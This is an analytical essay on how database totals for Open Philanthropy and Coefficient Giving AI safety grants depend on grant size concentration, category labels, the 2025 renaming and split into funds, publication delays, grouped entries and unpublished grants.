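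A grant's recorded dollar amount stays fixed unless staff edit it, so exchange rates alone don't make two downloads of the database disagree. They could cause a difference if staff replace a published estimate with the converted amount, or add money to a grant at a new rate. The amount listed for ARENA changed in May 2025, but Open Philanthropy gave no reason, so it is unclear whether exchange rates contributed.

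The known revisions affect yearly totals much less than booking multi-year grants at approval does. The $550,000 added to the internship grant is about 1 per cent of Open Philanthropy's AI safety spending in 2023. Still, the entries don't preserve earlier amounts, so an analyst who wants a total to be reproducible should save the downloaded file and publish its date.

### How a few grants can decide a year

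The mean AI safety grant in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* is 6.5 times the median. This ratio gives a rough idea of how unequal the grants are if their sizes follow a known distribution. In reply to a reader, *Open Philanthropy’s AI grants* tested two distributions. The test clearly rejected a normal distribution, or bell curve (p = 3 × 10⁻²⁰), but did not reject a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve (p = 0.3). That doesn't prove the amounts are lognormal, but it makes the assumption reasonable for an estimate.

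In a lognormal distribution, the spread of the logarithms depends only on the ratio of mean to median:

σ = √(2 × ln(mean / median))

A ratio of 6.5 gives σ of about 1.93. With about 200 grants, the ten largest would then account for about 61 per cent of the money, and the hundred smallest for less than 3 per cent. An analyst could therefore miss all hundred of the smallest grants and still have about 97 per cent of the total.

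The actual grants are at least roughly consistent with this. The model predicts that the largest 1 per cent of grants (two grants) would make up about 35 per cent of the total. CSET's grants of $55 million and $38.9 million make up 28 per cent of the $336 million, if *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counted both in full.

Open Philanthropy's grants are also more unequal in size than those of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller AI safety funder whose money comes mainly from Jaan Tallinn. That fund's median AI safety grant is $100,000 and its mean is $274,000, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*. Under the same assumption, its largest 5 per cent of grants would account for about 41 per cent of its money. An error in one large entry therefore tends to matter more for Open Philanthropy's total than for the smaller fund's.

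The effect on a single year depends on how many grants that year contains. If the sizes were independent draws from the lognormal distribution, a year with 30 grants would have a standard deviation about 1.2 times its expected total, so the total could easily double or halve by chance. With 226 grants, the number that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted for 2025, the standard deviation would fall to about 43 per cent of the expected total. These figures probably overstate the role of chance, because a funder with a budget may make fewer other grants after approving a very large one.

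Even so, a few grants greatly increase the total in some years. The January 2021 grant to CHAI and the two CSET grants that year add up to about $59 million, more than the $46 million Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2023. Anyone comparing the totals for those two years could conclude that Open Philanthropy had lost interest in AI safety, even though CHAI and CSET were still using money it had approved earlier. In 2023, one $6.9 million grant to Epoch made up 15 per cent of the total.

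By 2025 there were more grants, so each one was on average a smaller share of the total. The $28.7 million for FAR.AI was about 7 per cent of the roughly $400 million in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. But in 2026 Coefficient Giving began making much larger grants. It reports that most of its grants over $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from that year. Besides the $68 million for Epoch and $160 million for Resolution, it recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab. These three commitments total about $298 million, or three-quarters of the value of all 226 grants counted for 2025.

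Spreading each grant over its term would reduce Redwood's $70 million to about $35 million a year and Epoch's $68 million to about $23 million. But Coefficient Giving's announcement of the Resolution grant, its largest AI safety grant to date, gives no term, so an analyst has to guess how many years to spread it over.

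## How category labels decide which grants count

A grant counts towards a database total only if the analyst's filter selects it, and most filters use the focus area. But Open Philanthropy filed many training programmes for AI safety researchers under capacity building, and some other AI work under a general label for global catastrophic risks. It also changed the labels in late 2025.

### What the AI focus area held

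Grants in the AI focus area ranged from technical research to policy. Twenty-five consecutive entries in Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants, apparently from early 2025, include $680,000 for research on AI benchmarks, $240,597 for a project on export controls for AI chips, $3.6 million for the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study trends in AI, and $461,069 for Training for Good, which runs a fellowship in European technology policy.

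Two of the 25 grants, $2.32 million to Global Shield and $580,236 to Good Ancestors Policy, were for advocacy on global catastrophic risks in general. If part of that advocacy concerned pandemics or nuclear war, a total for the AI label includes some money for other causes.

The label may also reflect which team handled an application. In its call for proposals, *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Open Philanthropy's capacity building team asked people whose projects also fitted another team's call to apply to that team. It said that it might also redirect applications itself, and that the line between capacity building and direct research "can be fuzzy".

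For example, the call lists ML4Good's AI safety bootcamps as capacity building that Open Philanthropy had funded, but a $140,382 grant for those bootcamps has the AI label. The call also lists MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, whose $660,000 grant for research expenses has the AI label too. But ARENA, a similar programme, received its 2025 grant under capacity building.

### AI work under other labels

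A filter for the AI label probably misses the most money in capacity building. By July 2025 Open Philanthropy had made more than 1,310 capacity building grants totaling over $500 million. That is more than the $336 million that *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* counts as AI safety spending, although the two totals may overlap.

The capacity building programme had a special focus on AI and biosecurity, but Open Philanthropy did not say what share went to each. Some of its grants are clearly about AI, such as the $2,344,072 that Longterm Wiki's *ERA* records for two fellowships on reducing risks from advanced AI and a conference on technical AI governance. Others have little to do with AI, such as $600,000 to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge part of their income to charity. An AI safety total therefore counts some unrelated money if it includes the whole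 label, and misses grants like ERA's if it leaves the label out.

The programme was also once called "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)", after the view that improving the long-term future is a moral priority. The page for the Giving What We Can grant instead uses the phrase "growing and empowering the community of people focused on global catastrophic risk reduction". An analyst who searches descriptions for only the latest name will miss grants like this one.

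The general label for global catastrophic risks also covered some AI funding, including the five general-support grants to the Future of Life Institute. Teaching grants are especially hard to divide between AI and other risks. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education* records $1.5 million over two years for fellowships, research and other student activities, led by two academics who teach a course on preventing human extinction. AI was presumably one of the topics, but the description doesn't specify its share.

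Forecasting grants could fall under several labels. Open Philanthropy filed $39,000 for student forecasting competitions under capacity building, while Epoch AI's work on forecasting AI development was in the AI focus area. It also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $125,000 for a project on "red-line" evaluations, which test whether an AI system has crossed a threshold of danger. An analyst who searches only for organisations devoted to AI could easily miss that grant.

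Some grants had several purposes from the start, but the downloadable file had only one column for recording them. Open Philanthropy wrote that a grant to the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, fitted both the AI focus area and global catastrophic risks in general. The grant was also relevant to the funder's interest in growing the effective altruism community.

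### Two grants from 2025

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,037,061 for ARENA and $4,132,488 for Epoch AI, or about $5.2 million together. Both work on AI, so an AI safety spending total could reasonably include both grants. Filtering by the AI label may return only one of them or neither, depending on which copy of the database you use.

Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)* and an earlier version of Open Philanthropy's grant page both put the ARENA grant under capacity building, so the label is not a copying error. Yet both pages describe the aim as preparing people to contribute "directly to AI alignment in technical roles". The earlier version also helps explain why the amount changed in May 2025. The grant rose from £817,200 to £845,790, so the change was not just a new exchange rate.

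The label on the Epoch grant depends on the source. In Longterm Wiki's scraped copy it is "Global Catastrophic Risks", although the text of the same entry gives AI as the focus area. In Open Philanthropy's own list it is the AI label, which matches the text on Good Ventures' website. Filtering Open Philanthropy's list for the AI label would keep the Epoch grant but drop the ARENA grant, which is 20 per cent of the money. Filtering the scraped copy the same way would drop both.

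Other grants have mismatched labels too. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch AI — FrontierMath Benchmark Improvements* puts a $70,000 grant for a mathematics benchmark under the general label, but Open Philanthropy lists it under AI. *Apart Research — AI Alignment Hackathons (2025)* also has the general label, although its text mentions capacity building. *Epoch — General Support (2022)* has the AI label for a $1.96 million grant, so someone using Longterm Wiki's copy could conclude that Epoch had lost its AI funding by 2025.

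A likely explanation is that the website attached more than one label to some grants. Open Philanthropy treated AI as a focus area within global catastrophic risks, so a grant could have had both the narrow label and the broad one. Open Philanthropy's list of AI grants shows only the broad label for an $885,000 grant to the University of Texas at Austin for AI safety research. If the scraped copy kept only one label per grant, it may sometimes have kept the wrong one. The same problem might explain why the downloadable file had so few grants with the AI label in 2022.

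Anyone using a copy of the database can check each grant's description, which usually ends by naming the focus area. Checking it would correct Epoch's label but still leave ARENA under capacity building.

The table uses Open Philanthropy's grant pages for ARENA's first grant, a later one in pounds and the 2024 renewal. For money that ARENA received through Conjecture, its host at the time, the table uses Longterm Wiki's *Conjecture — AI Safety Technical Program*.

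| Date | Amount | Focus area |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | $18,800 | AI |
| May 2023, through Conjecture | $223,569 | AI |
| Later than February 2023 | $127,350 | AI |
| July 2024 | $318,272 | Capacity building |
| January 2025 | $1,037,061 | Capacity building |

The Conjecture grant was one of a pair, and the table may omit the other, which went to AI Safety Support. Even so, the three grants with the AI label total about $370,000, while the two under capacity building total almost $1.36 million. In a series based on the AI label, ARENA's funding would appear to stop just as it was growing. The label had changed by July 2024, so even a series that ends before the 2025 reorganisation can have this problem.

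### The renaming and the split into funds

On 15 October 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed its AI focus area "Navigating Transformative AI". Coefficient Giving's *AI Program Update* (2025) says the old name had led some people to think the organisation opposed AI development in general. The new name was also meant to cover work on the benefits of AI, such as faster scientific discovery and better health.

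The category's stated scope widened, but the grants didn't change immediately. Most of the money still went towards preventing catastrophes, and Open Philanthropy said it wasn't leaving any area or changing how it evaluated grants. It expected to broaden its AI grantmaking over time, so a later total for the category could include grants for spreading the benefits of AI, which a strict definition of AI safety spending would exclude.

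The switch to funds on 18 November was the larger change for analysts. It divided capacity building between the Navigating Transformative AI Fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund, although the team stayed the same. Coefficient Giving calls the grants listed under each fund "featured grants", so the lists may not be complete.

| Period | Main AI category | Capacity building for AI | Capacity building across several risks |
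|---|---|---|---|
| Before 15 October 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence | Mostly a separate label | The same separate label |
| 15 October to 17 November 2025 | Navigating Transformative AI | As before | As before |
| From 18 November 2025 | Navigating Transformative AI Fund | Navigating Transformative AI Fund | GCR Opportunities Fund |

Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* counts more than 250 grants worth over $400 million in the GCR Opportunities Fund. The capacity building category alone had more than 1,310 grants by July 2025, so roughly a thousand of them are missing from that count. Many probably moved to the AI fund, although Coefficient Giving may also have grouped some small grants or left them out. The dollar amounts don't show how much moved, because the GCR Opportunities Fund may also contain grants that used to have the general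 label.

### Why a series can move without any change in giving

Suppose a funder gives $100 million every year for AI research and policy, $30 million for AI capacity building, and $20 million for capacity building across several risks. The table compares 2024, under the old labels, with 2026, under the new funds. Amounts are in millions of dollars.

| What the analyst adds up | 2024 | 2026 | Apparent change |
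|---|---|---|---|
| AI label, then AI fund | 100 | 130 | +30% |
| AI label and capacity building, then AI fund only | 150 | 130 | −13% |
| AI label and capacity building, then both funds | 150 | 150 | 0% |

The first analyst would report rapid growth and the second a decline, although the funder's giving had not changed. Comparing Open Philanthropy's $46 million for 2023 with the roughly $400 million for 2025 in *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has the same problem, because the 2025 figure includes grants from both the AI fund and the GCR Opportunities Fund. Relabelling is unlikely to explain most of such a large increase, but dividing one total by the other doesn't give a reliable growth rate.

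An analyst can build a consistent series by sorting grants by subject, with the same rule for every year, instead of relying on Coefficient Giving's current labels. The simplest scheme has three categories: grants for AI, grants for several risks including AI, and everything else.

An analyst can classify grants to recipients that work only on AI, such as ARENA and Epoch, by the recipient's name alone. For other recipients, it makes sense to check the largest grants first, since they make up most of the money. Grants made since mid-2025 are the hardest to classify because many have no written description. If the recipient of such a grant runs several programmes, the analyst may need to check the recipient's own website.

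An analyst can use an old download as a check by calculating the 2024 total under both the old AI label and the new AI fund's list. If the total is $100 million under the old label and $130 million under the fund's list, the new categorization adds $30 million, provided that both lists are equally complete.

Multiplying every earlier year's total by 1.3 would be a mistake, because the right correction may differ from year to year. Open Philanthropy filed ARENA under AI in 2023, for example, but under capacity building in 2024.

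### What sorting by title found in 2024

In *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* (October 2024), Thomas Barnes (22tom) selected grants with the AI label, excluded policy grants, and sorted the rest, mostly by title. He put 68 per cent of his $28 million total, about $19 million, under evaluations and benchmarks.

Barnes also found that spending on technical work other than evaluations fell from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023. He projected $10.8 million for 2024, which would be a fall of 83 per cent in two years.

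The sorting errors that Barnes acknowledged are hard to measure because grant titles often give little information. In the run of 25 AI grants from early 2025, seven titles, such as "Timaeus — Operating Expenses" and "UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab", give no indication of the kind of AI work beyond the recipient's name. These seven grants make up about 42 per cent of the money in that run. Someone who knows the organisations could classify most of them correctly, and Barnes looked up some grants, but he doesn't estimate in his post how much money he may have misclassified.

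The errors would have to be fairly large to overturn his main finding. Evaluations would fall below half of the total only if about $5 million of the $19 million belonged in other areas. A few large mistakes could do that, but scattered mistakes among small grants probably could not.

Missing grants could also change the result. In the comments, an Open Philanthropy staff member pointed out that two months of the year remained and that some approved grants were not yet on the website. They called $28 million a "modest underestimate" and said it wasn't directly comparable with the earlier years. Barnes's projection seems to scale ten months up to twelve, which accounts for the rest of the year but not for approved grants missing from the website. Evaluations would fall below half if more than about $10 million in other technical grants were missing.

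Another commenter noted that Barnes had left out capacity-building grants, which paid for a lot of training in technical safety. Including them would weaken his conclusion about evaluations, because the added training would reduce their share of the total. But it would strengthen his argument that most technical money went to "investment", meaning work such as evaluations and training whose benefits come later, rather than to "direct" work on making AI systems safer.

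The staff member agreed with most of the post and confirmed that many of the past year's technical grants had come through a call for proposals on evaluations. Evaluations therefore probably did dominate the technical grants under the AI label in 2024, though this may partly reflect the timing of that call. The staff member's stronger objection, which better labels wouldn't resolve, was to Barnes's view that evaluations do little to make systems safe. The staff member argued that alarming results can persuade people to put more effort into safeguards.

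The 83 per cent fall is less certain, because it compares an incomplete year with complete ones. Relabelling could also have exaggerated it, since ARENA lost the AI label during the same period. But ARENA's known funding in 2023 was less than 1 per cent of that year's $43.4 million, so relabelling would have made little difference unless many other grants had moved too.

### Three rules for inclusion

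The best rule depends on what the total is for. A narrow rule counts only grants with the AI label. A middle rule adds grants under other labels whose purpose clearly concerns AI. A wide rule also adds everything under capacity building and the general label for global catastrophic risks.

The table applies all three to seven grants discussed above: the two 2025 grants to Epoch and the grants to ARENA (2025), ERA, Apart Research, Giving What We Can and the student forecasting competitions. It uses the original AI label for Epoch.

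| Rule | Total for the seven grants | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $4.2 million | How much did the AI programme recommend? |
| Middle | $7.7 million | How much was for reducing risks from AI? |
| Wide | $8.4 million | How much supported AI safety and the wider field around it? |

Across these seven grants, the narrow rule leaves out 46 per cent of the middle total because it excludes ARENA, ERA and Apart Research. The grants aren't a representative sample, so the proportions don't apply to the whole database.

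The narrow rule is easy to reproduce with the same copy of the database, and it suits questions about one programme's decisions. Barnes's analysis is narrower still because it leaves out policy. It can show what the AI team funded in technical safety, but not how much Open Philanthropy spent on training safety researchers.

A donor who wants to know how neglected AI safety is should prefer the middle rule, because someone who trains with ARENA may go on to work on alignment regardless of which team paid for the course. The drawback is that the analyst has to judge each doubtful grant, such as Stanford's $1.5 million for education about several risks, so it is worth publishing a list of those grants and totals with and without them.

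The wide rule requires fewer judgements and gives a rough upper limit on published AI safety grants, if they all fall under the selected labels. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* uses a version of this rule for 2025, which is reasonable for people seeking grants because both funds may support their work. But the GCR Opportunities Fund also supports the effective altruism movement and research on other risks, so the bulletin's $400 million may overstate the money for AI safety alone.

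### The grant to OpenAI

Sometimes all three rules include a grant that may not belong in the total. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year for three years, and placed the grant in the AI focus area. OpenAI was then a non-profit, and Open Philanthropy (2017) described most of its work as advancing the state of the art in AI. This differs from AI safety research, and some people who worry about catastrophic risks would say it increases those risks.

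Open Philanthropy expected the grant's benefit to come mostly from a partnership with OpenAI and partly from the money. Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another board member. He planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this grant for general support.

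The argument depended partly on how soon AI might transform society. Open Philanthropy thought that if this happened within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than organisations that worked only on reducing risk. Close involvement with OpenAI could also help Open Philanthropy understand the field and build relationships with leading researchers.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The label reflects the funder's view of the grant's purpose, so an analyst might reasonably want a more independent judgement before counting all $30 million as safety spending.

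Open Philanthropy's whole grant to OpenAI belongs in a total for what the AI programme recommended, and in a total for what funders gave in the hope of reducing AI risk. A total for spending on safety work should include only part of the grant, but Open Philanthropy gave no estimate of how much of OpenAI's budget went to safety. Leaving the grant out entirely would be too strict, because OpenAI did some safety research.

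A grant from later the same year is much easier to classify. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* lists $3.75 million over three years for an organisation that planned to spend the money on reducing risks from AI. Both grants have the AI label and cover three years, but OpenAI's is eight times as large, so the grant with the less certain connection to safety adds much more to the database's 2017 total.

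The choice also affects estimates that cover several years. OpenAI's grant makes up about 9 per cent of the $336 million total in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, if that total includes the grant in full. In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, assuming that the analysis counted the whole grant in 2017, removing it would increase the estimated growth in yearly giving from about $9.3 million to $10.4 million, because the total for that early year would be smaller.

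## Grants that are missing, late or grouped

Open Philanthropy left some grants out of its database, published others months after approving them, and sometimes combined several in one entry. The database's web page linked to Open Philanthropy's principles for including grants, but none of the five columns in the downloadable file indicates that any are missing. Someone who has only the file could easily take it for a complete record.

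### From approval to publication

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* lists the steps that followed a grant's approval. The right-hand column of the table shows how each step could affect the public list.

| Step | Possible effect on the list |
|---|---|
| Staff consider whether to publish a page for the grant | The grant never appears |
| The communications team drafts a description | The grant waits in a backlog |
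| The staff member who investigated the grant reviews the draft and may ask for edits | Further delay |
| The investigator may send the draft to the grantee, who may suggest corrections | Further delay |
| Open Philanthropy publishes the page | The grant waits for the grantee's own announcement, or shares a page with similar grants |

Some grantees asked Open Philanthropy to wait to publish their grants until they had sent out a press release or built a website for the project. A new organisation may take a while to do either, so its first grant could easily appear later than an established organisation's renewal.

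Coefficient Giving typically publishes an entry "within a few months" of making the grant, and still sometimes waits for the grantee's announcement. Most entries added since mid-2025 have no summary, so staff have less to draft and review. That should make publication faster, but "a few months" is too vague to show whether it has.

Some delays have no clear end. Karnofsky (2016) wrote in *Update on How We’re Thinking About Openness and Information Sharing* that even a grant's date, amount and recipient could be sensitive, and that Open Philanthropy would then hold back the entry "until and unless" it had settled on a good way to communicate about the grant. He expected this to be rare. Outsiders can't distinguish a grant held back this way from one that staff have decided never to publish.

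### Three reasons for leaving a grant out

By July 2025 Open Philanthropy gave three reasons for not publishing a grant, and its wording left room for others:

- **Safety.** Some grantees live in countries whose governments have a history of targeting people who run charitable projects.
- **Impact.** Some grantees work on contentious political issues, and information about their work could help opponents prepare to counter them.
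- **Privacy.** Some grantees ask Open Philanthropy not to publish their grants.

All three concern the grantee, but Karnofsky's 2016 reasons for withholding basic information also included risks to the funder, such as harassment by people who opposed its goals. Another risk was that the public might misinterpret a grant, which would take a lot of time to correct. He gave AI as an example, because some people would see the organisation as alarmist and hostile to technology, and others as obsessed with technology and overconfident. He thought it had largely managed these risks so far, though doing so had taken considerable time and care.

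Political opponents use information about grants. Fox News' *Philanthropy group ripped for bankrolling 'radical' defund the police, anti-ICE groups* lists old criminal justice grants, including $11.75 million to the Alliance for Safety and Justice in three payments between 2016 and 2018. A critic it quotes accuses the funder of "quietly" supporting radical projects, although the database published exact amounts like these. A spokesperson replied that the organisation had stopped making such grants in 2021. The article doesn't show that the publicity damaged any grantee's work, and none of the grants concerned AI. But a grantee in AI policy might reasonably worry about similar coverage years after receiving the money.

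### Why policy grants may be missing more often

The second reason, impact, probably keeps more AI policy grants than AI research grants off the list. This is an inference, because neither Open Philanthropy's nor Coefficient Giving's description of the process breaks down the unpublished grants by subject.

Policy groups often want laws that other people are trying to stop. If the funder publishes a large grant to such a group, opponents learn whom it is backing and how heavily, perhaps before the campaign has begun. Karnofsky also singled out policy as an area where information about grantees' plans could help people with directly opposing goals. By contrast, a university lab that studies how neural networks work usually plans to publish its results, and few people would gain from knowing its budget in advance.

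Open Philanthropy clearly had no general rule against publishing AI policy grants. Its *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records $1,167,513 for work on AI policy, and Open Philanthropy also published its support for Good Ancestors' policy advocacy in Australia. The published policy grants might still be the less contentious ones. Some research grants are probably missing too, because the safety and privacy reasons for omitting grants could also apply to technical researchers, for example if they live under a hostile government.

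If the inference is right, a database total understates spending on policy by a larger proportion than spending on technical research. So if the database shows that Open Philanthropy gave twice as much to research as to policy, that ratio is uncertain even if every published grant is in the right category.

### How delay makes the latest year look low

Delay affects recent years most, because older grants have had time to appear. For example, a hypothetical funder approves $100 million in AI grants in its first year and $120 million in its second, in equal amounts at the end of each month. Half of each month's money appears on the public list after two months, another 40 per cent after four months, and the last 10 per cent, which is for grants waiting for an announcement, after a year.

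| Date of download | Year 1 on the list | Year 2 on the list | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of year 2 | $100 million | $82 million | −18% |
| Three months later | $100 million | $107 million | +7% |
| Six months later | $100 million | $114 million | +14% |
| Twelve months later | $100 million | $120 million | +20% |

The funder raised its giving by a fifth, but a list downloaded at the end of the second year will show a sharp fall. Barnes's analysis of technical grants had the same problem in October 2024.

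An analyst who saved a copy of the list a year earlier can correct for the delay:

estimated final total = latest year's total so far × (previous year's final total / previous year's total at the same stage)

In the example, the list showed $68.3 million for the first year at the end of that year and $100 million later. Multiplying $82 million by 100/68.3 gives the correct $120 million.

The correction works only if the pattern of delays stays the same. If publication became faster after mid-2025, a correction based on 2024 would make later totals too high. It also can't account for an unusually large grant waiting for a press release. The simplest alternative is to leave the most recent few months out of any comparison, or to wait until the following summer to report a year's total.

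Copies of the list can add further delay. The website *EA Grants Database* uses a script to combine several funders' published lists. A user noticed that it had no Coefficient Giving grants since September, although the farm animal welfare fund's page had newer ones. The site's maker fixed the problem, but an analyst who downloaded the data before then might have concluded that the funder had nearly stopped giving. Comparing the newest entry in a copy with the newest one on the fund's own page would catch this kind of error.

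### Grouped entries, contracts and missing names

Open Philanthropy sometimes published several similar grants on one page, such as those for its university organiser fellowship. The $1,167,513 entry for the Safe AI Forum combines two grants, as does the $580,236 entry for Good Ancestors. Another entry covers six prizes, worth $20,000 in total, for winning teams in the AI safety category of a hackathon.

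These three entries contain ten grants. Grouping them doesn't change the total, but an analyst who counts entries will find three grants instead of ten, with a mean of about $589,000 instead of $177,000. Grouping could also shift money between years if staff approved the grants at different times, because each entry has only one date. The 226 grants that *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counted for 2025 may also be entries, in which case the number of grants would be higher.

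Coefficient Giving's counts suggest that many small grants no longer have separate entries. A March 2026 copy of the AI fund's page, *Navigating Transformative AI*, showed "480+ grants made". Adding the GCR Opportunities Fund's 250 or so gives roughly 730, but the two funds took over 1,310 capacity building grants. More than 500 grants are missing from the counts, and the real number must be higher because the AI fund's count also includes research and policy grants.

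Grouping probably explains much of the gap, since capacity building included many similar awards to students and other individuals. Money from grouped grants is still in the total. If Coefficient Giving left the grants out instead, the total is too low, though probably not by much if most were small. It isn't possible to tell from the counts alone which happened.

The database also leaves out some contracts. Open Philanthropy sometimes published contracts for "grant-like" purposes, such as research on a priority topic, but not other contracts. Coefficient Giving now says only that it "may" publish information about contracts. If it paid one group $500,000 to study AI risk through a grant and another the same amount through a contract, the public list might show only the grant.

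In 2023 Open Philanthropy also stopped naming most individuals who received grants, and removed names from some older pages. The amount and focus area stayed, so this doesn't change a total by itself, but it makes double counting harder to detect. If an unnamed researcher received $60,000 from Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund lists a $60,000 grant for similar work, an analyst can't check whether they are two grants or one that passed through both funders. The new practice had exceptions, such as the hackathon entry, which names two of the winners.

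### "Almost all" grants, and how much money

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy said it published "almost all" of its grants. Coefficient Giving now says each fund's database includes "the vast majority" of that fund's grants. Neither statement includes a percentage. The newer claim may be slightly weaker, but it is more useful for an AI total because it applies to each fund separately. The older claim covered all causes together, so it could have been true even if a fair number of AI grants were missing.

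Coefficient Giving used the phrase "featured grants" when it announced the funds and again as a heading on the AI fund's page. "Featured" may simply mean "listed", since Coefficient Giving also uses the word "featuring" when it claims that the lists are nearly complete, and the 226 entries for 2025 seem far too many for a selection of highlights. If the word does mean highlights, as it does on most websites, the lists would be a poor basis for any total.

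The percentage of grants published, even if known precisely, is a poor guide to the percentage of money they cover. If Open Philanthropy published 95 per cent of the roughly 200 AI safety grants in the earlier lognormal estimate, ten would be missing. The list would still have about 99 per cent of the money if each missing grant were worth the median of $257,000, but only about 39 per cent if the missing grants were the ten largest.

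The second case is unrealistic, because Open Philanthropy published very large AI grants, such as those to CSET and OpenAI. But a single omission could matter. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which is as much as 140 grants of median size. If the 2025 lists had omitted one more grant that large, they would still have contained 226 of 227 grants (99.6 per cent), but only about 92 per cent of the total value.

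The claims about completeness don't cover grants that Open Philanthropy never meant to list, such as those Good Ventures chose itself outside the focus areas. Good Ventures says these came to around $4 million in 2023, compared with $575 million in grants that Open Philanthropy recommended.

*AI Safety Funder Bulletin* counts roughly $400 million in public grants for 2025, but its author doesn't know the value of the unpublished AI grants. The two funds' full total should therefore be at least that high, barring errors in the entries.

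### The retreat from detailed write-ups

In its early years, Open Philanthropy published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote openly about the possible downsides of new hires. It also generally published a detailed write-up of each grant, including its hopes and reservations.

Even then, Open Philanthropy wrote very little about some grants. It gave two reasons on an old policy page. Writing took staff time, and grantees were sometimes uncomfortable with what it wanted to share. It also wanted to be able to skip a write-up in such cases without making the grant look extremely unusual. Readers therefore couldn't assume that a short page meant a sensitive grant.

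In September 2016, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would no longer publish detailed write-ups by default. He said GiveWell had to show all its reasoning because its main purpose was to make recommendations to the public. But Open Philanthropy's purpose was to give as effectively as it could and share what it learned, and he thought it could do that without explaining every decision.

Karnofsky mainly argued that explanations had come to take more work and be less useful. Open Philanthropy now relied heavily on specialists and on judgements that were hard to summarise. He had spent more than 70 hours on two blog posts about why AI risk was a good cause for philanthropy, and they gave only a broad outline of the case. Because general readers never saw the full argument, they rarely offered useful criticism, and most of it came from people who already knew the field.

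Public write-ups had also become extra work. Programme officers used to write one document that both recommended a grant internally and explained it to the public. By 2016, other staff wrote the public version separately, which gave programme officers more time for their main work.

These are fairly good reasons for not explaining every grant at length. They hardly apply to basic data, and Karnofsky said that Open Philanthropy would usually still list the date, amount, recipient and focus area. They also don't explain why the file had no column for a grant's duration.

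By 2024 many of the public explanations for grants were very short. On 17 February that year, a critic looked up the largest grant in each of 30 categories. The grants averaged $14.2 million in 2022 dollars, but the main text for 23 of them was a single paragraph. The critic thought grants of $1 million or more might deserve longer explanations.

Another participant in the discussion defended the short write-ups. They had seen some of Open Philanthropy's internal analyses and thought they were pretty good, but expected critics to treat ordinary mistakes as proof of incompetence if the analyses were published. They argued that making the analyses more accurate would then take more effort than it was worth. Others answered that GiveWell publishes its calculations, has changed its estimates when readers found problems, and has kept a good reputation.

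GiveWell's example shows that a funder can survive such criticism, but not that the work would be worthwhile for Open Philanthropy, which mainly needed to convince Tuna and Moskovitz. A more modest reply in the same discussion was that a funder could write more than one paragraph without publishing its whole analysis. Open Philanthropy instead stopped writing summaries for most grants in mid-2025. When it changed its name to Coefficient Giving that November, it explained that its early "radical transparency" had not scaled well as the organisation grew.

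One participant asked how much would be gained if a funder that makes many small grants wrote full descriptions of a random tenth of them, chosen after its funding decisions. If Coefficient Giving did this for its AI grants, analysts could compare the descriptions with their own guesses from the titles and estimate how much money they had miscategorized.

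## Database totals compared with the organisation's own figures

Coefficient Giving has reported two series of yearly totals for its AI giving. One covers only technical safety research, and the wider one covers "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", where fieldbuilding means training people and setting up organisations. The best-documented database totals for the same years do not cover the same set of grants as either series.

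| Period | What the stated total covers | Stated total | Nearest database total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Technical safety | $46 million | $28 million, counted in October |
| 2024 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | – |
| 2025 | Technical safety | $157 million | – |
| 2025 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $351 million | About $400 million, for two whole funds |
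| August 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | $352 million | – |
| All of 2026, expected | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding | Over $1 billion | – |

The technical series comes from Berger's letter of March 2026, and the wider one from Coefficient Giving's post about scaling up its work on AI and biosecurity. The post dates from about 9 September 2026. Coefficient Giving launched a call for founders, *Project Tailwind*, on the same day as the post, and last modified the call's web page on 9 September. The post's author had led the AI and biosecurity grants for 18 months, which fits the organisation's president, who leads both areas, according to Coefficient Giving's page *Emily Oehlsen*, and took over the AI work in March 2025. The wider totals therefore probably come from the person in charge of the grants, who published the 2024 total about 20 months after the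 year ended.

### Whether the wider series includes policy

Coefficient Giving does not say whether the wider series includes governance and policy grants. The most natural reading is that it leaves them out, because a writer who meant to include policy would probably have named it. The same post mentions a new head of AI policy work in Washington but does not connect his work to the totals.

An estimate from the previous autumn also suggests that the organisation gave more than $168 million for AI in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for the whole AI safety and security field, of which $168 million would be 22 to 37 per cent. This is a low share for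 the field's largest funder, and counting policy grants would raise it. But the estimate is rough and may use a broader definition of the field.

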